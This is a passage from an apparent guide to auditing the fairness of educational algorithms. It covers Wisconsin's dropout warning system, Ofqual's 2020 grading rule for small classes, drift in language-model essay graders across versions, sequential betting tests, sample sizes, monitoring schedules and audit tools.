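The Markup (2023), an American technology news outlet, reported that the label "may not have helped students at all". The figures are consistent with that, but also with a gain of 11 points, which would be a remarkable success for a label. Including students up to 0.02 from the line lowered the estimate for all students to 2.4 points, and the interval still included zero. The smaller estimate for non-white students would be worrying if it were real, but these intervals are too wide to show whether the label helped one group more than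 another.

The method also measures the effect only near the line, so it doesn't show whether the label helped students with much lower scores, whom counsellors were supposed to see first.

Another weakness is that the login records can't show whether anyone looked at these students' scores when it mattered. The study included only districts whose staff had logged in at least once a year, about two-thirds of all districts. But the records begin in 2018, and the students should have entered high school between 2014 and 2017. Even a recorded login would prove little, because staff could download every score in a single visit and never open the file.

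Wisconsin DPI told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system and would withdraw the data from 12 October 2023, while it explored tools that met the current needs of staff and students.

### Why an accurate warning may change little

A warning can help only if someone acts on it. The department recommended that schools prioritise high-risk students but did not require it, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to help the labelled students effectively. Staff may also disregard a system's advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen employment caseworkers received a tool for recommending training and other programmes to jobseekers but largely ignored it.

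Even when staff act, the students at greatest risk are not always the ones who benefit most. Suppose tutoring would raise one student's chance of graduating from 30% to 32% and another's from 70% to 85%. A perfectly accurate risk score would rank the first student as the higher priority. A school might still choose that student because the need is greater, but it should do so knowing that the second would benefit far more.

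A school may also learn little from a score that it couldn't learn more easily elsewhere. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about schools and districts, such as average test scores and spending per student. They then looked at the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk under each model. Of these students, 61% graduated in the first model's group and 68% in the second's, so adding individual records identified only seven more future non-graduates per 100 students selected.

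The researchers conclude that directing help to struggling schools would raise the state's graduation rate just as much. They assume, but did not test, that the same help raises a student's chances by the same amount in both groups. They acknowledge that targeting schools would miss some struggling students in successful districts. A major advantage of this approach is that schools can use the money for things that flagging individual students cannot trigger, such as smaller classes.

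Mia Townsend, a student interviewed for The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), also thought the state should use the predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children. Other students in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) were surprised that the system existed. One Black graduate, Christopher Lyons, said it made students of colour "feel like they're separated". A few interviews can't establish how most students felt, but they reveal a possible harm that graduation records would not. An auditor should ask flagged students what help they received, whether anyone told them about the flag, and whether teachers treated them differently afterwards.

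### England's 2020 grades and the rule for small classes

An exemption can create a disparity even when the main formula treats every school alike. England cancelled its 2020 exams because of the pandemic, so the exams regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award grades. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes the method, including how it applied to A levels, which students usually take at 18.

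For each subject, schools submitted the grade that teachers thought each student would probably have achieved, along with a ranking of the students. Ofqual then predicted what share of the school's students would reach each grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who reached the grade, q is the share of this year's students expected to reach it given their earlier exam results, p is the same expected share for past students, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available. In Ofqual's example for grade A or better, c was 19.7%, q was 22.2%, p was 18.8% and r was 0.89, so the predicted share was 19.7 + 0.89 × (22.2 − 18.8), or 22.7%.

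The school in the example had 35 students, so the formula provisionally gave the top eight in the ranking an A or better. The ninth got a B, even if the teachers had predicted an A. A final step moved some students near a grade boundary up or down to keep national results close to a national prediction.

The formula was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades there. It measured class size with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either this year's class or the historical data is small:

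H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of students this year, and n₂ is the number in the historical data. If H was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the formula alone set their grades. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10, which avoided a sudden change at a single class size.

The next table applies the rule to three invented classes. In each class, the teachers would give 50% of students an A or better and the formula would give 25%.

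| Students this year | Students in past data | H | Weight of teachers' grades | Predicted share with A or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% | 32.5% |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 0% | 25% |

Small classes had an advantage because they kept their teachers' grades, which were generous. Teachers' grades would have given an A or better to 37.7% of A-level entries, compared with 25.2% in 2019. In music, 69% of schools and colleges had classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, and the share of A grades or better rose by 16.5 percentage points. In mathematics, only 9% had classes that small, and the share rose by 0.8 points.

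The rule did not mention the type of school, but results differed by type.

| Type of school or college | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 | Change | Change in C or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Academy (state-funded) | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 points | +1.9 points |
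| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 points | +0.3 points |

The likely reason is that independent schools teach more small A-level classes, while colleges teach more large ones. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference the rule caused, because they don't separate small classes from large ones. The comparison also depends on the measure. Relative to their 2019 results, independent and comprehensive schools both gained about a tenth at A or better, and comprehensives gained slightly more at C or better. The colleges did worse than both on every measure.

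Ofqual had expected small classes to gain. It tested the rule on 2019 results, assuming that teachers would put 30% of students one grade too high, and found that A grades or better would rise by 0.89 points overall. It could have offset this by lowering grades in larger classes, but decided not to because those students would then have done worse than the formula alone predicted. The decision still left them worse off relative to students in small classes, which matters when both compete for the same university places.

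Ofqual's executive summary reports no evidence that the process introduced bias. The equality analysis behind this statement checked whether the relationship between grades and students' backgrounds had changed since 2018 and 2019. An auditor examining the exemption would also record H and each student's grade under both methods, then compare the two sets of grades by school type.

A note on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) records the decision of 17 August to award the teachers' grades instead. Students kept their calculated grade if it was higher (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). The decision ended the special treatment of small classes, but some differences between types of school remained. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades had risen slightly more in independent schools than elsewhere, and somewhat less in sixth-form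 colleges at A level.

### When teachers can overrule the software

Ofqual's formula overruled teachers, but most marking software leaves the final decision to them, and they may correct its marks more often for some students than for others. Suppose software gives 10 of 100 native speakers and 10 of 100 English learners a mark that is too low. A test of the software alone would show no disparity. But if a teacher then corrects eight of the native speakers' marks and only three of the English learners', two native speakers and seven English learners still have a mark that is too low.

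The opposite can also happen, when a teacher who knows the students corrects a bias in the software. To tell which is happening, the auditor logs both the software's mark and the final mark, and has other teachers mark a sample without seeing either. A low override rate does not prove that the software is accurate, because a teacher who sees its mark first may be reluctant to change it. Hiding the software's mark on a random share of the work would show how much seeing it influences the teacher.

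Workload probably also matters. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that a lecturer who reads 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each reads and writes 85,000 words for one assignment. Copeland, who manages quality assurance at a business school, argues that students lose access to their lecturer's expertise if the lecturer leaves most of the feedback to AI. This is an opinion piece, but an auditor can test the concern by recording how long teachers spend on each piece of work. If a teacher checks the first ten essays carefully and approves the last ten in seconds, a student's chance of a correction depends on their place in the pile. Sorting the pile by surname or class could then put one group at a disadvantage.

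### How help changes the next year's data

Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk prediction should be a "self-negating prophecy", because help should stop it from coming true. That creates a problem when developers train the next model on the results.

Suppose a school uses a model to flag students whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least 30%. The school has 100 students from the town and 100 from outlying villages, all with poor attendance and a 40% risk without help. The model flags all 200, and the school offers them tutoring after lessons. Tutoring halves the risk, but the village students can't attend because they have to catch the bus home. The school then trains a new model on that year's results and uses it for a similar set of students.

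| | Town students | Village students |
|---|---|---|
| Drop out in the first year | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Risk predicted by the new model | 20% | 40% |
| Flagged in the second year | No | Yes |
| Drop out in the second year | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

In the second year, the school offers tutoring only to the students who can't use it. Dropouts rise from 60 to 80 because the first year's tutoring made town students look as if they didn't need any. If the school retrains the model on the second year's results, it will flag both groups again and the cycle will restart.

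The tutoring also distorts the audit, because the model appears less accurate when the tutoring works better. In the first year, 80 flagged town students stay in school. A simple count of false alarms includes all 80, although 20 of them would have dropped out without tutoring.

Training on several years of data slows this cycle. If four earlier years without tutoring were also in the training data, the new model would put the town students' risk at 36% and still flag them. Wisconsin trained its models on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 used data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016. Any effect of the warnings would have taken years to enter or leave the training data.

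An auditor can detect the problem if the school records who received help, when and how much. The auditor can compare flagged students who got help with those who did not, but the two groups may differ in motivation or family support. If there are more flagged students than tutoring places, the school can allocate the places by lottery. The auditor can then estimate the risk without tutoring from the outcomes of the students who were not selected.

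### Judging a system by what students learn later

Some educational tools improve dashboard figures without improving learning. Suppose a writing assistant suggests better sentences, and English learners accept more of its suggestions than native speakers do. The gap in essay marks may close within weeks even though the gap in unaided writing has not changed. Auditors who checked only the marks would conclude that the tool had worked. One expert in Fenu and colleagues' study wanted institutions to let a "learner advocate" investigate whether a system harms students' later success. In this example, the advocate would compare the two groups' results in a later exam taken without the assistant.

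Later results are hard to attribute to one tool. A school might introduce a warning system in the same year it hires two more counsellors, and either could raise the graduation rate. Randomised trials can separate these effects. In a trial by the US Department of Education that Perdomo and colleagues describe, about half of 73 schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students at those schools were chronically absent. The trial found no effect on suspensions or low grades, though a year may have been too short to show one.

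Liu and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from Georgia State University, where advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. The students received advice as well as predictions, so the result is good evidence that the combination works, but it does not show that the predictions were necessary. To isolate their contribution, a trial would have to give both groups the same amount of advising and let only one group's advisers see the predictions.

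Fairness audits need even more data, because they have to compare the tool's effect between groups. In Wisconsin, 1,888 students near the cut-off were enough to estimate the label's effect to within about seven percentage points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many students, and an estimate of the difference between two groups is less precise than an estimate of the overall effect. One school will rarely have enough students, so it would have to pool its results with other schools that use the same tool.

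In the meantime, a school can track each group through the steps that should lead to better learning. If 90% of flagged native speakers but only 60% of flagged English learners are offered tutoring, the school has a disparity to fix now, whatever the graduation rates are four years later.

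## Testing repeatedly after release

When the students, the tasks or the system changes, the auditor must check whether an earlier audit result still holds. Repeating the same statistical test every month is a poor way to do this, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Statisticians have designed tests whose results an auditor can check as often as necessary, but these tests still need enough cases, and some require conditions that schools can't meet.

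### How an audit expires

Supplier updates are the best-documented cause. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The paper makes five comparisons between an older model and a newer one from the same company.

| Change of model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
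| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were statistically significant. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' writing would have appeared much worse, even though the essays were the same.

Sunkavalli did not compare groups of students, but an equal drop in everyone's scores can widen the gap in pass rates between groups. Suppose 80 of 100 native speakers and 70 of 100 English learners score at least 600 and pass. If every score falls by 133 points, only students who would have scored at least 733 still pass. If 60 native speakers and 30 English learners still pass, the ratio of the English learners' pass rate to the native speakers' drops from 0.88 to 0.50.

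The same product can also change over time. *Large language models and automated essay scoring of English language learner writing* (Pack, Barrett and Escalante, 2024) tested four language models, and Gayed reports that their marks correlated less strongly with human marks at the second of two dates. An old version may also become unavailable. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 before the model could mark the English essays.

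Editing a prompt can have a large effect, and the effect may differ between versions of a model. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had language models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the papers in the main sample as worth accepting, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, rated only 12% as worth accepting. Guo then added to the prompt that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6's figure rose to 92%, further from the stated rate, and Opus 5.5's stayed at 12%.

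Guo also replaced the standing instructions that the client program, the software between the user and the model, sends with every request. A one-line version lowered Opus 4.6's figure to 57% and changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. The effects may differ in size for school essays, since these tests used research papers. But a learning platform that sends hidden instructions to a model could change students' marks in the same way, even if the school and the model's supplier changed nothing.

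An average can hide much of what an update does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared two versions of Mistral Small as reviewers of research proposals and found that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% differed between the two. Tie-breaking may explain much of this, since 93% of the scores were identical. A college that fills a course from such a ranking would still admit different students after the update.

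Replacing one component can undo a repair to another. Park and colleagues' reranker corrected for the bias of one language model, so it could make another model's answers more biased.

New students can make an audit out of date even if the software stays the same. Gayed's scoring model marked down strong essays by East Asian-language speakers about twice as often as those by European-language speakers. If a school audits the model when the school has only European-language speakers and then enrols students from Korea, the audit will not have measured how often the model marks down strong essays by the new students.

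There is less evidence on changed curricula, but it is more reassuring. Gayed's model was about equally accurate on all eight unfamiliar essay questions, and it did no better on those close to its training topics. But all eight required an argument, so they provide no evidence that the model would be as accurate if a school started using it for laboratory reports.

Harm can also grow when nobody changes the system. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 learners working with software that chose exercises to match their estimated ability. Two groups started with equal ability, but the software rejected correct answers from the group with non-standard English five percentage points more often. The researchers took that figure from the worst of three language models they had tested as graders. The software treated the errors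 as a sign of low ability and set easier exercises, from which the group learned less. The result depends on how the simulation models learning, but it gives an auditor a reason to track the difficulty of the exercises each group receives, because a monthly check of the grader would find the same five-point gap every time, even as the harm grew.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a perfectly fair system has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests a new set of students every month, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, over a year and 84% over three years.

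Adding each month's students to the earlier ones slows the accumulation of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

The auditor could divide the 5% among the 12 tests, which keeps the yearly total at or below 5%. Each test would then need about 75% more cases to detect the same gap, and the auditor would have to fix the number of tests in advance.

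### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that an auditor can check after every new case. An imaginary gambler bets that the system is unfair, and the gambler's wealth measures the evidence of unfairness.

To apply it to a reading screener's false negative rate, the auditor needs children whom a specialist has found to need help. The auditor takes them in pairs, one English learner and one child who speaks English at home, and gives each child a 1 if the screener missed them and a 0 if it flagged them. D is the English learner's number minus the other child's, so it is 1, 0 or −1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake before seeing each pair. Then:

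new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × D)

The alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1 divided by the error level, or 20 for an error level of 5%. The table uses six invented pairs and a constant stake of 0.4.

| Pair | English learner | Child who speaks English at home | D | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missed | Flagged | 1 | 1 × 1.4 = 1.40 |
| 2 | Flagged | Flagged | 0 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Missed | Flagged | 1 | 1.40 × 1.4 = 1.96 |
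| 4 | Flagged | Missed | −1 | 1.96 × 0.6 = 1.18 |
| 5 | Missed | Missed | 0 | 1.18 |
| 6 | Missed | Flagged | 1 | 1.18 × 1.4 = 1.65 |

Nine wins without a loss would take the wealth past 20, as would 14 wins with three losses along the way.

If the screener is fair, D is as likely to be −1 as 1, so the gambler's wealth stays the same on average, whatever the stake. Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20. If the chance of getting there were more than 5%, the gambler's average final wealth would be more than 5% of 20, which is the starting wealth of 1. But the average can't rise, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor looks.

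This guarantee holds for any stake chosen before the result is known, but the stake affects how soon the test detects a real problem. Suppose the screener misses 30% of English learners who need help and 20% of other children who need it. The best constant stake is about 0.26, which reaches 20 after roughly 225 pairs on average. A stake of 0.6 would gradually lose almost everything, even though the screener is unfair. Chugg and colleagues' method starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each result, within limits of −0.5 and 0.5. A negative stake is a bet that the screener misses more of the children who speak English at home, so the test can detect a gap in either direction. Because the method starts without a good stake, it will usually need more than 225 pairs here.

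The researchers compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. The ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms unless the researchers corrected for the repetition. The corrected tests generally took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness.

A school may accept a very small gap. To allow a tolerance of ε, the auditor plays two games, one for each direction, and multiplies wealth by 1 + stake × (D − ε) in the first and 1 + stake × (−D − ε) in the second. The stakes can't be negative, and the auditor raises the alarm when wealth in either game reaches 2 divided by the error level, or 40. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a stake of 0.4, a win multiplies wealth by 1.38, and a tie now reduces it by 2%. The closer the real gap is to the tolerance, the longer the test takes.

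The test requires either a representative sample of the children the screener serves or a known probability of selecting each child, so that the auditor can weight the results. It can detect a gap that opens partway through the year, but the researchers guarantee detection only if the gap then persists, so the test may never detect a gap that lasts one term.

If the auditor restarts the test at a wealth of 1 after every software update, each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm. An auditor who expects five versions in a year can keep the total chance of a false alarm within 5% by testing each version at the 1% level, which means raising the alarm when wealth reaches 100. Five is a realistic number, since Guo counts five versions of Claude Opus released between February and September 2026.

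### Monitors that estimate the size of the gap

A betting alarm indicates that a gap exists but not how large it is. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes software monitors that estimate the size of the gap as an interval and update it after every decision. The interval narrows as results accumulate.

A confidence interval that is updated over time can come with one of two guarantees. A pointwise guarantee at 95% means the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value on any given day. A uniform guarantee at 95% means there is a 95% chance that every day's interval contains the true value. A school that will look only once, on a date chosen in advance, can use the pointwise interval, which is narrower. A school that checks every week and acts the first time the interval excludes zero needs the uniform one, because repeated checks raise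 the chance of a false alarm, as they do with an ordinary test.

These monitors assume that events form a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state, and that the probabilities never change. If only part of the state is observable, the method also assumes that the system has run long enough for its behavior to stabilize, and it requires a known limit on how long past states continue to have a significant effect. A school has no obvious way to establish that limit. The assumption of unchanging probabilities is a bigger problem after an update, which can change them. If the gap was zero for the 900 students before the update and has been 20 percentage points for the 100 since, the average over all 1,000 is only two points. The auditor should therefore start a new interval for each version.

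*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) explains that a monitor can always calculate the difference in outcomes so far by counting, without making any assumptions. But it can't establish how fair a system will be in the long run without assumptions about how the system changes, because a system that has behaved one way for years could start behaving differently tomorrow.

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for changing populations. In its lending example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by one point, so the monitor can calculate how each repayment changes the group's average. It also requires data on each person's group, the decision and the person's response, and it assumes that the response is immediate. In education, the equivalent would be knowing exactly how much a tutoring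 session raises a child's reading ability. Schools rarely know this, so the method is better suited to quantities with fixed rules, such as attendance points, than to learning.

### Many groups at once

An auditor who watches ten groups has ten chances of a false alarm. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) gives each group its own gambler and compares ways of combining the gamblers' wealth. In this example with four groups, the combined wealth must reach 20 to raise the alarm.

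| Combined figure | One group badly served (wealth of 160, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3) | All groups slightly badly served (wealth of 3 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest wealth divided by 4 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Average | 40 | 3 |
| Product | 9.6 | 81 |
| Half the average plus half the product | 25 | 42 |

The standard correction divides the largest wealth by the number of groups. It works well when one group has a severe problem but can't combine weak evidence from several groups. Multiplying the groups' wealth combines weak evidence but works less well when only one group has a problem. The researchers recommend the last row, a balance of the average and the product, because an auditor seldom knows in advance how many groups are affected. In their simulation with 250 streams of data, the balanced test was nearly as fast as the best alternative whether few or most of the streams had a problem.

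The method assumes that every group supplies a new result at each step and each group's results come from an unchanging distribution. If a district has thousands of native speakers and 12 deaf students, the test can advance only as fast as the deaf students' results arrive. Multiplying also requires the groups' results to be independent. They wouldn't be if the auditor compared every group with the same native speakers, because an unusual result for the native speakers would affect every comparison. The auditor could instead compare the software's marks with human marks within each group, or replace multiplying with averaging, which doesn't require independence. An alarm means that at least one group has a problem, but the auditor still has to find out which.

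Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't require a list of groups in advance. The auditor sets a minimum standard, such as 80% correct marks, and tests whether every subgroup above a certain size meets it. After each result, the auditor can decide which kind of student to test next. For instance, the auditor might suspect that the software marks only half of essays by newly arrived immigrant students correctly. Under one of the researchers' formulas, each wrong mark then multiplies the evidence by 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and each correct one by 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. After seven wrong and seven correct marks, the evidence is about 23, enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

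A small number of cases can reveal a failure only when the failure is severe and the auditor guessed where to look. Zhou and colleagues reached conclusions with as few as 20 cases in some experiments. A pass is harder to interpret because it certifies the whole system only if the auditor's search would eventually find any failing subgroup that exists. Otherwise, it means only that this auditor didn't find one.

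### When the auditor sees only the output

An outside auditor can often only submit cases and record the outputs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studied how much it helps to see more than the final decision. The audited models predicted whether Americans earned more than $50,000, and the auditor tested whether the gap in selection rates between men and women exceeded five percentage points. The table gives the average number of cases needed for two models. A score is the model's estimated probability, and a logit is the number the model converts into that probability.

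| Real gap in selection rates | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

More detailed outputs reduced the number of cases examined here, but the benefit was less consistent when the researchers compared only people who really earned more than $50,000. For one model with a gap of 2.0 points, within the limit, scores cut the average from 2,711 cases to 1,060, but the auditor who saw logits often reached no conclusion. For another model, with a gap of 7.5 points, the auditor who saw only decisions reached no conclusion in 80% of runs, and scores and logits did not clearly help. A test of all 3,362 people in this income group was right every time, but the comparison is unfair to the sequential test because the researchers defined the right answer as the gap among those same people.

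Testing only scores can also miss differences in decisions. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.55, while half of another group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects everyone in the first group and half of the second. An auditor who gets scores should also convert them to decisions and test those.

The method assumes that the model doesn't change during the audit and that the auditor has cases with known groups and, where necessary, known outcomes. Its stopping limits come from a classical test but don't guarantee a particular error rate. In one setting, the test wrongly rejected an acceptable model in two of 20 runs. An auditor who needs a guarantee that holds under constant checking should use the betting test with a tolerance.

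### How many students a check needs

Before starting, the auditor should calculate how many cases it would take to detect a gap that matters. For a single comparison of two false negative rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number per group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% significance level. For rates of 20% and 30%, n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290. Only students who needed help count towards n, and the last column assumes that one in four did.

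| False negative rates | Children who need help, per group | Children to screen, per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 4,360 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 1,160 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 | 314 |
| 20% and 50% | 36 | 143 |

A school with 20 English learners a year, five of whom need help, would take 58 years to reach 290 who need help. Even with unlimited data on the comparison group, children who speak English at home, the auditor would need about 165 English learners who need help.

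Children in the same class also tend to have similar results because they share a teacher and a room. If each class supplies five relevant children and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the required sample rises from 290 to about 410.

### Small schools

Several schools can pool their results if they use the same version, cut-off and prompt. Twenty schools with five relevant English learners each per year would reach 290 in about three years. The auditor should calculate the gap within each school before combining the figures. Otherwise, a school with noisy classrooms and many English learners could make the screener look biased against English learners everywhere.

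A small school can check the software much sooner than it can check outcomes, by having the software re-mark a fixed set of essays. Sunkavalli calculated that a set of 20 would have detected four of the five model changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, a drop of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Small sets are enough because each essay's new mark is compared with its old one, which removes the differences between students.

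Fairness monitoring needs a larger set, because the auditor has to compare how much marks changed in each group. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 100 points, close to the largest in Sunkavalli's data, detecting a 50-point difference between two groups takes about 63 essays from each. Few schools could assemble that many, but a district could assemble one set for all its schools.

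The essays should stay private. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the first author of each of 27 published papers from the title alone, and a model may not mark an essay it saw in training the way it marks a new one. The set also can't reveal problems with new tasks, so the auditor has to add essays when the curriculum changes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine outside education. People relabel a sample every week, and the team checks newly added titles separately because problems appear there first.

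Human markers can drift too. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), changes from one fortnight to the next explained 1.4% of the variation in an AI agent's ratings, and adding the identity of the human rater raised this to 16.2%. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two raters. Double marking won't reveal a change if all the raters become stricter together, but mixing some old essays into the new batch without telling the raters would.

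### Late outcomes and missing demographics

A dropout model's errors may take years to emerge. In the first year, a college learns which students have already left but not which of the others will graduate, so it can calculate how many early leavers the model missed but can't yet calculate false alarms. Early leavers may also be easier to predict than later ones. The auditor should keep each entry year separate, store the model version that made each prediction, and calculate final error rates only when the outcomes of all students in that entry year are known. By then the supplier may have replaced the model, so the college also needs earlier evidence, such as whether flagged students are offered help.

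A school that uses a reading screener can get outcomes sooner by paying for specialist assessments. These have to include some children whom the screener did not flag, because otherwise the school will never discover a missed child. If a specialist sees every flagged child and a random fifth of the others, each child in that fifth counts five times in the false negative rate. Chugg and colleagues' test can use these weights, but it then takes longer to reach a conclusion.

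Missing demographic records can make an error rate appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a screener misses 30 of 100 English learners who need help. The next year the results are the same, but the school has not recorded the first language of 40 of the 100 children, including 20 whom the screener missed. The recorded false negative rate falls from 30% to 17%. The auditor should therefore track the share of missing records alongside the gap. If a school can't collect first language for everyone, it can ask just the families of children in the specialist sample, because the calculation uses only those children.

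### A monitoring schedule

A district that uses software to mark essays and screen students' reading could make the following routine checks. The dates and limits are examples, and the district should set its own before it sees any results.

| When | Routine check | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Every week, and before any marking that counts towards a grade | Re-mark the fixed essays and compare the change in marks between groups | Repeat the check the next day, and pause automatic marking if the result is the same |
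| With every batch of work | Have two people mark a random sample without seeing the software's marks | Retrain the markers, or correct the software's marks |
| Whenever specialist results arrive | Update the betting test for each group | Start a full re-audit if the alarm sounds |
| Every term | Count the students entering and leaving each component, the overrides and the missing records, by group | Investigate any group whose share has changed by more than a fifth |
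| Every year | Calculate final error rates for each entry year with complete outcomes | Compare them with the last full audit |

The weekly check can raise false alarms if it repeats an ordinary significance test. If the software's marks vary at random, testing at the 5% level for 40 school weeks gives an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring the same result on two days before raising an alarm cuts this chance to about 10%, if the two results are independent.

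Some events call for a full re-audit even if all routine check results are normal, because the checks cover only the tasks, groups and uses the auditor already knew about.

| Trigger | What the re-audit must cover |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or withdraws a model | The new model and the end-to-end result, for every group |
| A group missing from the last audit reaches a size set in advance, such as 5% of students | All components, with work from that group |
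| Teachers introduce a new kind of task | New examples with human marks, and the marking scheme |
| Staff start using the output for a different decision | The harms, the measures and the cut-off |
| A betting alarm sounds, or several students or teachers report the same problem | The whole pipeline, to trace the cause |

Smaller changes, such as an edited prompt or a new word list, don't always need a full audit. The auditor can run the fixed essays or recordings through the old and new versions before release. If no group's results change by more than the agreed limit, the auditor records the edit and the district can release it. Otherwise, the edit needs a re-audit first. The comparison should always include the version from the last full audit, because ten edits that each lower English learners' scores by two points would all pass a five-point limit if each were compared only with the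 version before it, even though together they lower scores by 20 points.

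## Audit tools and the people who use them

To follow a monitoring schedule, a district needs software that calculates error rates and a way for teachers and students to report faults that no error rate covers. Code libraries can calculate the rates for someone who can program and already has the data. End-user audits let people who use a system or are affected by it look for faults and report them. These audits produce examples of faults but can't establish how common the faults are.

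### Code libraries and visual tools

Fairlearn, begun at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, developed by IBM, are free Python libraries. The user supplies a table with one row per person, giving the system's decision, the correct decision and the person's group. For the invented reading screener, either library would return each group's false negative rate. Both also include methods for reducing gaps between groups. Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, uses a similar table and produces a report comparing each group's rates with those of a reference group.

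The user has to supply the column of correct decisions, which in that example came from a specialist, because no library can generate it. The user also decides which part of the pipeline the audit covers by choosing what to put in the decision column. Entering the screener's flags tests only the screener, but if the school recorded which children eventually got help, the user can enter that record instead and test the whole pipeline with the same code.

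FairCompass, a research prototype, replaces some of the programming with charts. It searches for subgroups that a model may treat differently, and its decision tree helps users decide which fairness measure to use, such as error rates or precision. Users still need data on people, groups and outcomes.

### Tools for people who don't program

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a website for auditing software that scores how toxic an online comment is. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the steps of an audit. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale, and IndieLabel uses these ratings to predict how the user would rate a much larger set. The user then picks a topic, sees where the predicted ratings differ from the software's scores, and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes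 about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit Perspective API, a widely used comment filter. They found problems that experts had already reported and others that had received little attention. For example, the filter missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that minority communities had reclaimed.

IndieLabel can work from so few ratings because it also uses the filter's training data, which includes many other people's ratings of comments. A school that wanted to audit written feedback this way would first need a large collection of feedback rated by many teachers. IndieLabel's predictions can also be wrong, so the user should read some of the comments before reporting a disagreement as a fault.

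Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students at an American university use WeAudit to audit Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The students could compare the images from two prompts side by side, read examples of earlier audits and see which topics other students had covered. They used a form to report what they had seen, why it was harmful and to whom, and what a corrected image would look like.

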